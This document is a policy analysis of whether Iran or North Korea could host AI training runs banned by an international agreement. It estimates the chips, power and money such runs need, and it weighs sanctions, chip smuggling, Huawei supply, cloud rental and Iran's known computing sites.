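# Whether Iran or North Korea Could Host Frontier-Scale AI Training

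## What frontier-scale training takes in chips, power and money

The most capable AI models are trained at a small number of very large computing sites, most of them in the United States. Because these sites are expensive and conspicuous, some proposals for controlling advanced AI would limit the computation used to train a model. States that stayed outside such an agreement could weaken it. Iran and North Korea are obvious candidates, since both are under heavy sanctions and both have pursued nuclear programmes that other governments tried to stop. If most states agreed to limit AI training, could a developer carry out a forbidden run in Iran or North Korea?

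A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights from data, done once on many chips working together. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. A training haven is a state outside an agreement that could host a training run the agreement forbids.

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving tasks. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small amount of data, and it costs far less than training from scratch. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. With these cheaper routes, a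 state that could not host a large run may still benefit considerably from a model that somebody else trained.

The size of a training run, or its "compute", is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The chips that supply compute are accelerators, which are built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Huawei's Ascend. Because their speeds differ a lot, Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI computing, counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Chips specialised for other work don't count. ASIC miners, for example, can only do the calculation that earns bitcoin, so they can't contribute to a training run however much electricity they use. Export controls are the rules, mostly American, on who may buy accelerators and the tools that make them.

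"Frontier-scale" training uses about as much compute as the largest training runs of the day. That amount rises every year, which causes much of the confusion about Iran and North Korea.

### The arithmetic

Four numbers fix the size of a run:

total FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run actually gets. It stays well below one, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because some of them fail along the way. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of chips:

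chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Completing a 10^26 FLOP training run in that time therefore takes about 32,000 H100s.

Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in capital costs. That works out to about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 in capital costs per H100-equivalent.

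Neither Iran nor North Korea can buy hardware the way Amazon does. A site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that Huawei equipped with its own Ascend chips is a better guide to what the same work costs on Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion in November 2026. That is about 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100-equivalent, a third more power and over 50% more money than for Amazon.

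| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Power, New Carlisle rate | Cost, New Carlisle rate | Power, Horinger rate | Cost, Horinger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.5 MW | $16 million | 0.7 MW | $25 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 5 MW | $160 million | 7 MW | $250 million |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 50 MW | $1.6 billion | 67 MW | $2.5 billion |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 500 MW | $16 billion | 670 MW | $25 billion |

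These figures should be accurate to within a factor of two or so, which is enough here because the rows are a factor of ten apart. Slightly older assumptions of 1.4 kilowatts and $40,000 per chip would lower the 10^26 row to 45 megawatts and $1.3 billion. Cooling also makes the power rates a little uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives New Carlisle about 1,037 megawatts of IT power (the capacity for computing hardware alone), or 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For cooling and other overheads at peak, Epoch AI adds about 20 per cent at sites run by companies like Amazon and 40 per cent elsewhere. It estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

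The newest chips need less power. Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceX, draws only about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's figures for its power and capacity. On that hardware, a 10^27 run would need about 260 megawatts for computing, half the figure in the table. But export controls are strictest for this hardware, so a haven would more plausibly operate at the Horinger rate or worse.

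The number of chips needed also depends on their type. The 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger are about 112,000 physical Ascend chips, so a 10^26 run on the same mix would take some 45,000 chips. With Google's recent TPUs, accelerators that outperform an H100, the count would be closer to 13,000.

Utilisation and duration are less certain inputs. The 40 per cent utilisation is a working assumption, and a team with little practice at running large clusters would probably achieve less. At 20 per cent, every figure in the table doubles. Ninety days is on the short side of normal, as outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong.

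A developer could also use fewer chips and train for longer. Over a full year, the same arithmetic gives about 7,900 chips for 10^26 FLOP and about 790 for 10^25. Companies in a race can't wait that long, because a rival will have released something better. A government that wants to get past a legal limit and has no customers to keep might accept the delay. Epoch AI found that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so leading developers already trade time for chips.

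The dollar columns give the price of buying the machines and the building that houses them, which remain useful after the run. Renting the same capacity for 90 days would cost a fraction of that, if a provider were willing to rent it. Running at 50 megawatts for 90 days uses about 108 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which at ten cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $11 million, under 1 per cent of the hardware cost. The host's main power requirement is a steady supply of 50 megawatts throughout the run.

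The table leaves out the cost of experiments, because the formula counts only a single successful run and a good large run requires many smaller ones first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the leading companies spending a great deal of compute on experiments to find out which training recipes work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. A haven could skip some of them by copying a published recipe, but not if it hoped to match the best models.

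### The largest runs and sites of late 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the table's units, that is about 160,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days. Grok 4 dates from mid-2025, and larger runs have very probably taken place since, because training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

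The largest AI sites are another measure of frontier scale. As of November 2026, New Carlisle leads Epoch AI's ranking by IT power at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which led in September, has about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 as the largest in the world by computing capacity and puts Horinger at 7 per cent of it, which implies that Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

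With that input, the formula gives about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP for 90 days on the whole of Colossus 2, seven times the compute used to train Grok 4. This is a ceiling for such a site, not an estimate of any actual run, because, as Epoch AI points out, an operator may split a data centre among many jobs and users. Still, 10^27 FLOP or somewhat more is a fair reading of "frontier-scale" in late 2026. Horinger could deliver about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with every chip on the same job, half of Grok 4's total. Huawei designs its own accelerators and built Horinger in its home country.

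Colossus 2 would finish the smaller runs in the table quickly, taking about two and a half days for 10^26 FLOP, about six hours for 10^25, and a little over half an hour for 10^24.

The chips, power and money involved are all growing. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since the first Colossus opened in 2024, starting from about 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower doubling time of nine months for leading machines between 2019 and 2025. Its dataset of more than 500 systems covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so public lists leave out most of what exists. Epoch AI's list includes sites of roughly 100 megawatts and up, with a lower cut-off outside the United States. At either rate, the three smaller runs in the table fit on sites under 100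 megawatts.

The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter is growing more slowly than the biggest sites. It has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The chips for a 10^26 run would be 1.6 per cent of those shipments, and the chips for a 10^24 run less than one part in five thousand. The size of the world's supply won't be what stops Iran or North Korea, but whether they could get any chips by purchase, smuggling or rental is a separate matter.

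### Keeping up, or crossing a line

"Could Iran host a frontier-scale run?" has two quite different meanings, and the table already hints at why the answers might differ.

One definition of frontier-scale training, the frontier test, requires a state to keep up as the frontier moves. To pass it in late 2026, a state needs something like 320,000 H100-equivalents, half a gigawatt and $16 billion or more, and it has to keep spending. If the cluster took two years to build and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the frontier would by then be 25 times higher, and the new cluster would be suited to runs 4 per cent as large as the leaders'. Growth may well slow. Sites and chip sales are both growing less than fivefold a year, and Epoch AI expects that developers can't go on lengthening their runs much past 2027. Developers could still use more chips at once or spread a run over several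 clusters. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Even with slower growth, a state starting from almost nothing would have to keep up with a moving frontier.

The other meaning is crossing a fixed threshold, a set amount of training compute above which a law or an agreement applies. Call this the threshold test. Here the bar stays where the lawmakers put it, and three values come up most often:

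- 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than this.
- 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety and transparency at frontier AI companies, uses this figure to define a frontier model. The American AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025, used the same number.
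- 10^24 FLOP. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2025 an international agreement that would ban training runs above this size.

Of the three thresholds, only the one from Scher and colleagues would ban training above it. The EU and Californian thresholds determine which developers must assess and report risks, and developers who do so can train models of any size. New York and Illinois also have legislation aimed at frontier developers, which the non-profit AI evaluator METR covers in its *Notes* alongside SB 53. The threshold that matters for a training haven is whichever one a future agreement turns into a prohibition. Nobody knows what that will be, so it is sensible to check all three.

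At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute increases tenfold about every 17 months, so fixed thresholds fall behind quickly. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and extrapolating the trend gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and an earlier Epoch AI count found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The EU's threshold once covered only a handful of the largest models, but it is coming to cover ordinary commercial ones.

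Without an agreement, a state stuck at 10^25 FLOP while others train at 10^27 would be of fairly little concern. If most states stopped training above 10^24 FLOP under an agreement, a 10^25 run elsewhere would be ten times larger than any they could lawfully start. It would still fall far short of models that companies had trained before the ban, so how alarming it would be depends partly on what happens to those models. Breaking such an agreement would take a few hundred to a few thousand accelerators, compared with several hundred thousand to lead today's race.

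### Why the same compute buys more each year

Algorithmic progress also complicates the threshold test. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2030 will produce a better model than one of the same size today, because developers keep improving model designs, training procedures and choices of data. Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the compute required to reach a given level of performance.

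*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) directly measures how far improvements in data and models reduced the compute needed for training from 2019 to 2025. For each year, Patel and Han took a published open recipe for building and training a model and a public body of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, holding compute fixed, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

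At that pace, a 10^25 run in 2030 would match a run of 10^26 or slightly more using 2026 methods. Patel and Han used only public recipes and data, which chip export controls don't restrict, so a team in Tehran or Pyongyang could use them too.

A budget of 10^19 FLOP is a hundred thousand times smaller than even the lowest threshold, however, so the result may not hold for larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements are worth more at larger scales. It illustrates this with invented numbers for a design that saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If that pattern is common, the yearly gain at the scale of the legal thresholds is probably higher than 1.9-fold, and a 10^24 run benefits less than a 10^27 run. The leading companies also keep their best methods secret. Grok 4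 used more compute than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not judge it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers quoted by Transformer suspect that it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. A haven that had chips but not these methods might get a similarly disappointing return.

The most recent evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist reported in November 2026 how well the company's base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word or word-piece in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would score ln 4, about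 1.39.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's scores for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, equivalent to a fall in perplexity of about 2 per cent a year. Since a break in February 2026, log-perplexity has fallen roughly seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year, equivalent to a fall in perplexity of about 14 per cent a year.

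The chart does not establish a sevenfold jump in algorithmic progress, because it plots models against dates. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training FLOP, without which nobody outside OpenAI can separate better methods from bigger runs. gw argues that the timing fits what people in the industry already knew. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using a store of unused compute. gw thinks METR's report should have included this as the default hypothesis. It is plausible, and if it is right, some of the acceleration was a one-off.

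There are also doubts about the measure. The philosopher Toby Ord has wondered whether the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is not, but concedes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also notes that base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's products got much better over those almost three years. The products' gains came from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which log-perplexity does not measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses the same omission when presenting the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer.

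Further analysis has given mixed results. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for OpenAI's speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, and a less distinct speed-up for Anthropic. Two broad indices of finished models' capabilities show no matching break in early 2026. In an unpolished research note, METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, and that this ability can improve even when prediction does not.

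The evidence supports only a fairly modest conclusion about Iran and North Korea. Base models have improved quickly in 2026. An unknown part of that improvement comes from better methods, and older evidence from Patel and Han shows steady gains from public methods alone. Any fixed threshold for chips or power therefore permits more capable models below it each year, and crossing it becomes more consequential. Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits in terms of perplexity would solve part of this problem, because perplexity reflects better methods as well as more chips. But someone has to test the model, and a government hiding a training run would be unlikely to offer its model for testing. By contrast, outsiders can sometimes count chips and megawatts without the owner's help.

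### The order of the checks

Chips come first because the other quantities depend on the number of chips and because export controls apply to them most directly. Electricity comes next, with Iran's large cryptocurrency-mining industry as a useful comparison, and then money. The last two checks, which can't be calculated with a formula, are whether either state has engineers who can keep thousands of accelerators working on a single job for months, and whether the site could stay hidden and would survive if found and attacked.

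Each of these needs to be assessed at more than one scale of training, since a country might pass comfortably at 10^24 FLOP, struggle at 10^26 and fail at 10^27. A country that fails alone might still host training if a foreign government or company brought the chips, money and engineers, leaving the host to supply only power, land and protection. A country that fails even with a partner can still run, fine-tune or distil models that others have trained.

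A claim about what either country could train needs a number of FLOP and a date. The most common mistake is to answer without saying which test is meant. North Korea cannot build a gigawatt data centre, which is relevant to the frontier test, but this doesn't show that it couldn't break an agreement, which under the proposal by Scher and colleagues would take about 320 chips and half a megawatt. Similarly, 320 chips would fit in an ordinary building, but this doesn't show that Iran could become an AI power. The date matters because no known model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP before February 2025, and the largest machine can now perform that much computation in two and a half days.

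## How many AI chips each state could buy, smuggle or rent

Neither Iran nor North Korea makes AI chips, so every chip for a training run there would have to come from abroad. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 H100-equivalents, and one of 10^27 FLOP takes about 320,000. American law forbids almost all sales of such chips to either state. That leaves smuggled Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, and rented time on chips in other countries.

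### The bans and who enforces them

North Korea is under the broader UN ban. Security Council Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, bars all UN members from supplying it with machinery and electrical equipment. The resolution defines those goods by two chapters of the international customs code, which include computers and chips. The ban therefore covers ordinary gaming graphics cards as well as AI chips such as the H100.

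The ban remains in force, but the UN Panel of Experts that had reported on violations since 2009 closed at the end of April 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March. In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work. It has no Security Council mandate, and China and Russia are not members. Enforcement now depends on what each government does within its own borders, and mostly on China, because most of North Korea's trade is with China.

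UN sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury. The restored resolutions target Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and its arms trade. They don't ban computers in general, so a seller could argue that an AI chip for a university falls outside them. China and Russia also deny that the restoration was lawful. The UN sanctions therefore do little to restrain China and Russia, the two governments most able to supply Iran.

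The United States has had a near-total trade embargo on both states for decades, and its export controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology. A reseller in Dubai or Singapore who ships an Nvidia accelerator to Tehran breaks American law, even though the chip was made in Taiwan.

Washington can also punish foreign companies that handle no American products. On 24 August, the U.S. Treasury (2026) announced that it could now sanction anyone, anywhere, who operates in Iran's technology sector. The formal finding, U.S. Treasury's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 13902*, also covers digital assets, gold, aviation and shipping. The law firm Steptoe explains in *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* that such "secondary" sanctions can apply even to deals with no connection to the United States. A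 sanctioned company can lose access to the American financial system, and few firms with international business would risk that for a small Iranian order.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the export controls. The Trump administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the bureau for fiscal 2027, which would double its workforce, Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. But the extra staff will not focus mainly on Iran or North Korea. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in export-control cases, told Gerut that the top priority is "anything with a China nexus".

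### What smuggling to China shows

China is the only country for which anyone has made a careful public estimate of smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. It began with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism and totalling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undetected cases, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade is detected, with 25 per cent as the central guess. This gave a median of about 530,000.

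The other calculation uses journalists' reports of how many dealers sell restricted chips inside China and how many chips each one sold. Epoch AI multiplied these two numbers, then raised the total slightly to include buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two calculations, with more weight on the one based on court cases.

The estimate depends heavily on the guessed detection rate, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 data note in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the largest American indictment, the gap of about $3 billion would amount to about 170,000 H100-equivalents. This is below the low end of Epoch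 AI's range, as expected for a single route, and it probably overlaps with cases already on the list.

The figure of 660,000 chips smuggled into China is better read as an upper limit on what smugglers could bring into Iran than as evidence that they could bring in a few tens of thousands.

Smuggled chips sell for whatever buyers will pay. In two of Epoch AI's cases, dealers resold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million, and chips worth $180 million for $230 million. Anyone buying for Iran or North Korea would pay at least similar markups, plus a premium for the added legal risk.

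They would also be bidding against richer customers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies placing large Nvidia orders. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese dealer can sell to a local company openly. Selling the same chips to Iran could bring American sanctions on the dealer, who has many safer customers.

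Diverted systems also have to be maintained. Nvidia told Gerut that it "does not provide any service or support" for them. Chinese buyers can partly get around this because China has hundreds of thousands of these chips, along with repair shops and a trade in used parts. An isolated cluster in Iran or North Korea would need its own stock of spares, bought at the same inflated prices.

Finally, a large training run needs matching chips. The chips divide the work and exchange results after each of many thousands of steps, so the slowest chip or connection limits the speed of the whole cluster. Eight H100s usually come in one server with fast links between them, and the servers also need fast network equipment. A buyer who gathers 3,000 chips from a dozen sellers may end up with several generations of hardware and too little networking. Such a cluster would fall well short of the 40 per cent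 utilisation assumed in the previous section.

These obstacles matter much less for a small run. The 320 H100s for a 10^24 FLOP run would fit in 40 servers, and dealers in China routinely sell that many at once. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched Chinese marketplaces in December 2024 and found that the average server listing offered around 1,200 chips, though it warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS 2025). One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

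A 10^25 training run needs about 3,200 H100-equivalents, and several alleged smuggling schemes on Epoch AI's list were roughly that size, including ones of 2,400, 4,800 and 5,600 chips. A 10^26 run needs 32,000. Among the listed schemes with a named company or dealer behind them, only two were larger than that, at about 141,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, and both allegedly served China, the world's largest and richest market for smuggled chips. The next largest was about 10,000, so a scheme that supplied Iran or North Korea with 32,000 would be the third largest known of this kind.

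### Huawei's chips

A Chinese supplier could avoid some of these problems. Huawei can sell its Ascend accelerators in China without American approval, and it could provide matching hardware, networking and repairs together.

Supply is tight, however. Epoch AI's article on Chinese compute says Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025, and that these chips have high defect rates and are spread among many Chinese developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes much higher output of 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026.

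The consultancy SemiAnalysis forecasts higher Huawei production than CFR does. Its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Huawei had relied through 2024 and 2025 on a stockpile of chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and forecast that the stockpile would run out within nine months. It also expected SMIC, the main Chinese chipmaker, to have enough capacity to take over, which would make memory and other components the likelier constraint. Even so, neither forecast implies that Huawei will have chips left over after meeting Chinese demand. Smuggling also suggests that demand in China exceeds supply, since Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay up to double for smuggled Nvidia chips if they could easily get enough chips at home.

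For a 10^24 run, the shortage would hardly matter. The table compares the chips each size of run would need with the two sources of supply. The number of Ascend chips is calculated assuming the same mix as at Huawei's Horinger site, where about 1.4 physical chips equal one H100. The chips Huawei made in 2025 were weaker on average, so a buyer would have needed more of them.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Share of Epoch AI's median for smuggling to China | Ascend chips instead | Share of Huawei's 2025 target |
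|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.05% | 450 | 0.1% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 0.5% | 4,500 | 1% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 5% | 45,000 | 11% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 48% | 450,000 | 113% |

A shipment of 450 chips would not inconvenience Huawei's customers in China, so whether it happened would depend on what the seller had to lose. The best-known precedent is ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2017 it agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion for sending American equipment to Iran and North Korea. The following year Washington banned American companies from supplying ZTE because it had broken the settlement's terms, and ZTE had to stop most of its business until it paid another billion dollars.

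ZTE was vulnerable because it depended on American parts. Huawei has been under American export restrictions since 2019 and has rebuilt much of its supply chain without American parts, so losing access to them would hurt it less. But Huawei still sells phones and network equipment in dozens of countries and needs banks to handle the payments, so sanctions could still hurt it. A Chinese reseller with no foreign business would have the least to fear from American sanctions, and might well have a few hundred chips to sell. There is no public evidence that Huawei or anyone else has sent Ascend accelerators to Iran or North Korea.

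The Chinese government could also decide to supply its own chips. Whether it would depends more on its motives than on the market.

### Renting time on someone else's chips

A state could avoid shipping chips by renting them in another country from a cloud provider. At the lowest threshold, using 320 H100s around the clock for 90 days would take about 690,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2 million, compared with about $16 million to build the same capacity.

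A state that rents chips does not host the training run. The chips and power supply stay in the provider's country, under its laws. The provider can see how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and can shut off access partway through. If an international agreement banned the run, the breach would occur in the provider's country, and the government there would be responsible for stopping it. Renting compute therefore doesn't make Iran a haven for banned training, though any country that failed to supervise its data centres could become one.

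Current checks on customers are fairly weak, because screening names against sanctions lists works only if the provider knows who the customer really is. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies may generally use advanced chips in data centres outside China, subject to end-use rules and sanctions screening. The rules for Iran and North Korea are much stricter. American providers may not serve either government or, with narrow exceptions, anyone in either country. The sectoral finding of August 2026 also exposes foreign providers that serve Iran's technology industry to sanctions.

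The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without such "Know Your Customer" rules, which are similar to those banks already follow. If cloud providers had to verify the customer behind every job of a few hundred accelerators, renting would become much harder for a sanctioned state. But the rules would need to cover providers in many countries, because a customer turned away in one can try another.

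Neither state has been publicly caught renting accelerators for a training run, but Iran has benefited from training done elsewhere. Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company that sold Iran a satellite, used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train a model that analyses satellite images, according to an investigation covered in Shilov's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards paid about $36.6 million in September 2024 for control of the satellite, according to a Turkish report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia çiplerinin İran'ın ABD üslerine saldırılarıyla ilişkilendirilen uydu sisteminde kullanıldığı iddiası* (2026). The report describes Iran's use of the model in attacks on American bases as an allegation.

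According to InternetUA's *ЗМІ пов’язали чипи NVIDIA з атаками Ірану на військові бази США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Nvidia says its sales of these chips to Chinese customers followed the rules of the time and ended in 2023. CNBC's journalists, who did the original investigation, could not establish when the Chinese company got them. The A800 has the same computing speed as the older A100, so at Epoch AI's rate of roughly three A100s to one H100, sixteen A800s equal about five H100-equivalents. The chips were in China and belonged to a Chinese company, so they don't count towards Iran's holdings, but they show how little compute a narrow military model can need.

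### What Iran is known to have

Iran has long obtained computers despite sanctions. The clearest example is Simorgh, a supercomputer that Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran launched in 2021. Data Center Dynamics' *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer built with black market tech* gives its initial speed as 0.56 petaflops (one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), but notes that nobody had independently verified this.

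That figure is for the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations. AI training can use less precise numbers, and at 16-bit precision the machine was due to reach 30 petaflops by the end of its first phase, according to *Iran inaugurates national “Simorgh” supercomputer* by Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, the state firm behind the project. An H100 reaches about one petaflop at that precision, so Simorgh would be equivalent to around 30 H100s. In 90 days, it could perform about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the lowest threshold.

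The company also said later phases could raise Simorgh's high-precision speed from one petaflop to ten. If its 16-bit speed rose in proportion, the machine would reach 300 H100-equivalents, just short of what a 10^24 run needs. There is no public sign that this expansion happened.

Other Iranian researchers use gaming cards. *Pricing For Commercial And Business Usage*, a price list from a computing centre at the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM) in Tehran, lists several generations of Nvidia hardware for rent by the hour. The newest is the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. It takes about 28 of these to match the peak speed of one H100, and far more to match it in training a large model, because the cards have less memory and slower links. The list doesn't show how many cards the centre has, and a commercial price list may leave out its best equipment.

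The Iranian government has been trying to build something larger. In February 2025, an assistant to the vice president for science announced plans for three "GPU farms", with the first due at a university that May (*Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI*, 2025, from the Iranian news agency ANA). The plan slipped, and by August the vice president, Hossein Afshin, was promising to have all the GPUs running around the start of October (ANA's *VP*, 2025). He said that Iran had already procured the equipment, but that there might be a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances" (Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*).

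Afshin gave neither the number of GPUs nor their type. When Iran first announced the project, *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system* (Data Center Dynamics) also said it was unclear which chips the site would use. In March 2025, at the unveiling of the national AI platform, the software service that these chips are meant to run, Afshin said that sanctions came too late because Iran "has already obtained this technology" (Iran International, an opposition broadcaster). Officials in his position have good reason to exaggerate, and even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how much Iran obtained.

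Iran's published AI budgets give a rough upper limit. *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, collects conflicting figures of $50 million, $83 million and $100 million for government AI programmes around 2024. Afshin has said that his office spent a significant part of its resources on GPUs in the Iranian year 1403 (March 2024 to March 2025), according to *VP*, a notice from CISTC, a government centre for scientific cooperation. If Iran spent the entire $100 million on one site at the New Carlisle rate of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, it would get about 2,000 H100-equivalents. If it spent the whole sum on smuggled chips and put them in an existing building, it might get 3,000 or 4,000, roughly what a 10^25 run needs.

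The real number is probably much lower. The same budgets also had to pay for software, salaries and research grants. The national platform connected only 12 universities and nearly 20 companies, according to the CISTC notice, and a platform that size does not need thousands of accelerators. A few hundred H100-equivalents is a reasonable guess. However, the Revolutionary Guards run their own research programmes, and these figures don't include their spending.

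Iran has since lost some of whatever it had. On 6 April 2026, during the war that began in February, an American-Israeli airstrike hit the computing centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university's president wrote in an open letter that the strike destroyed servers and research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). He told reporters that the centre had spent two years training AI models in Persian and served hundreds of companies (Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*). The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), citing Iranian state media, reports that the centre also supported the national AI platform. Hearst (2026), of Middle East Eye, reports damage to several buildings, including those that housed an AI centre. None of these accounts gives the number of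 accelerators, and it isn't clear whether the new GPU farm was in the building.

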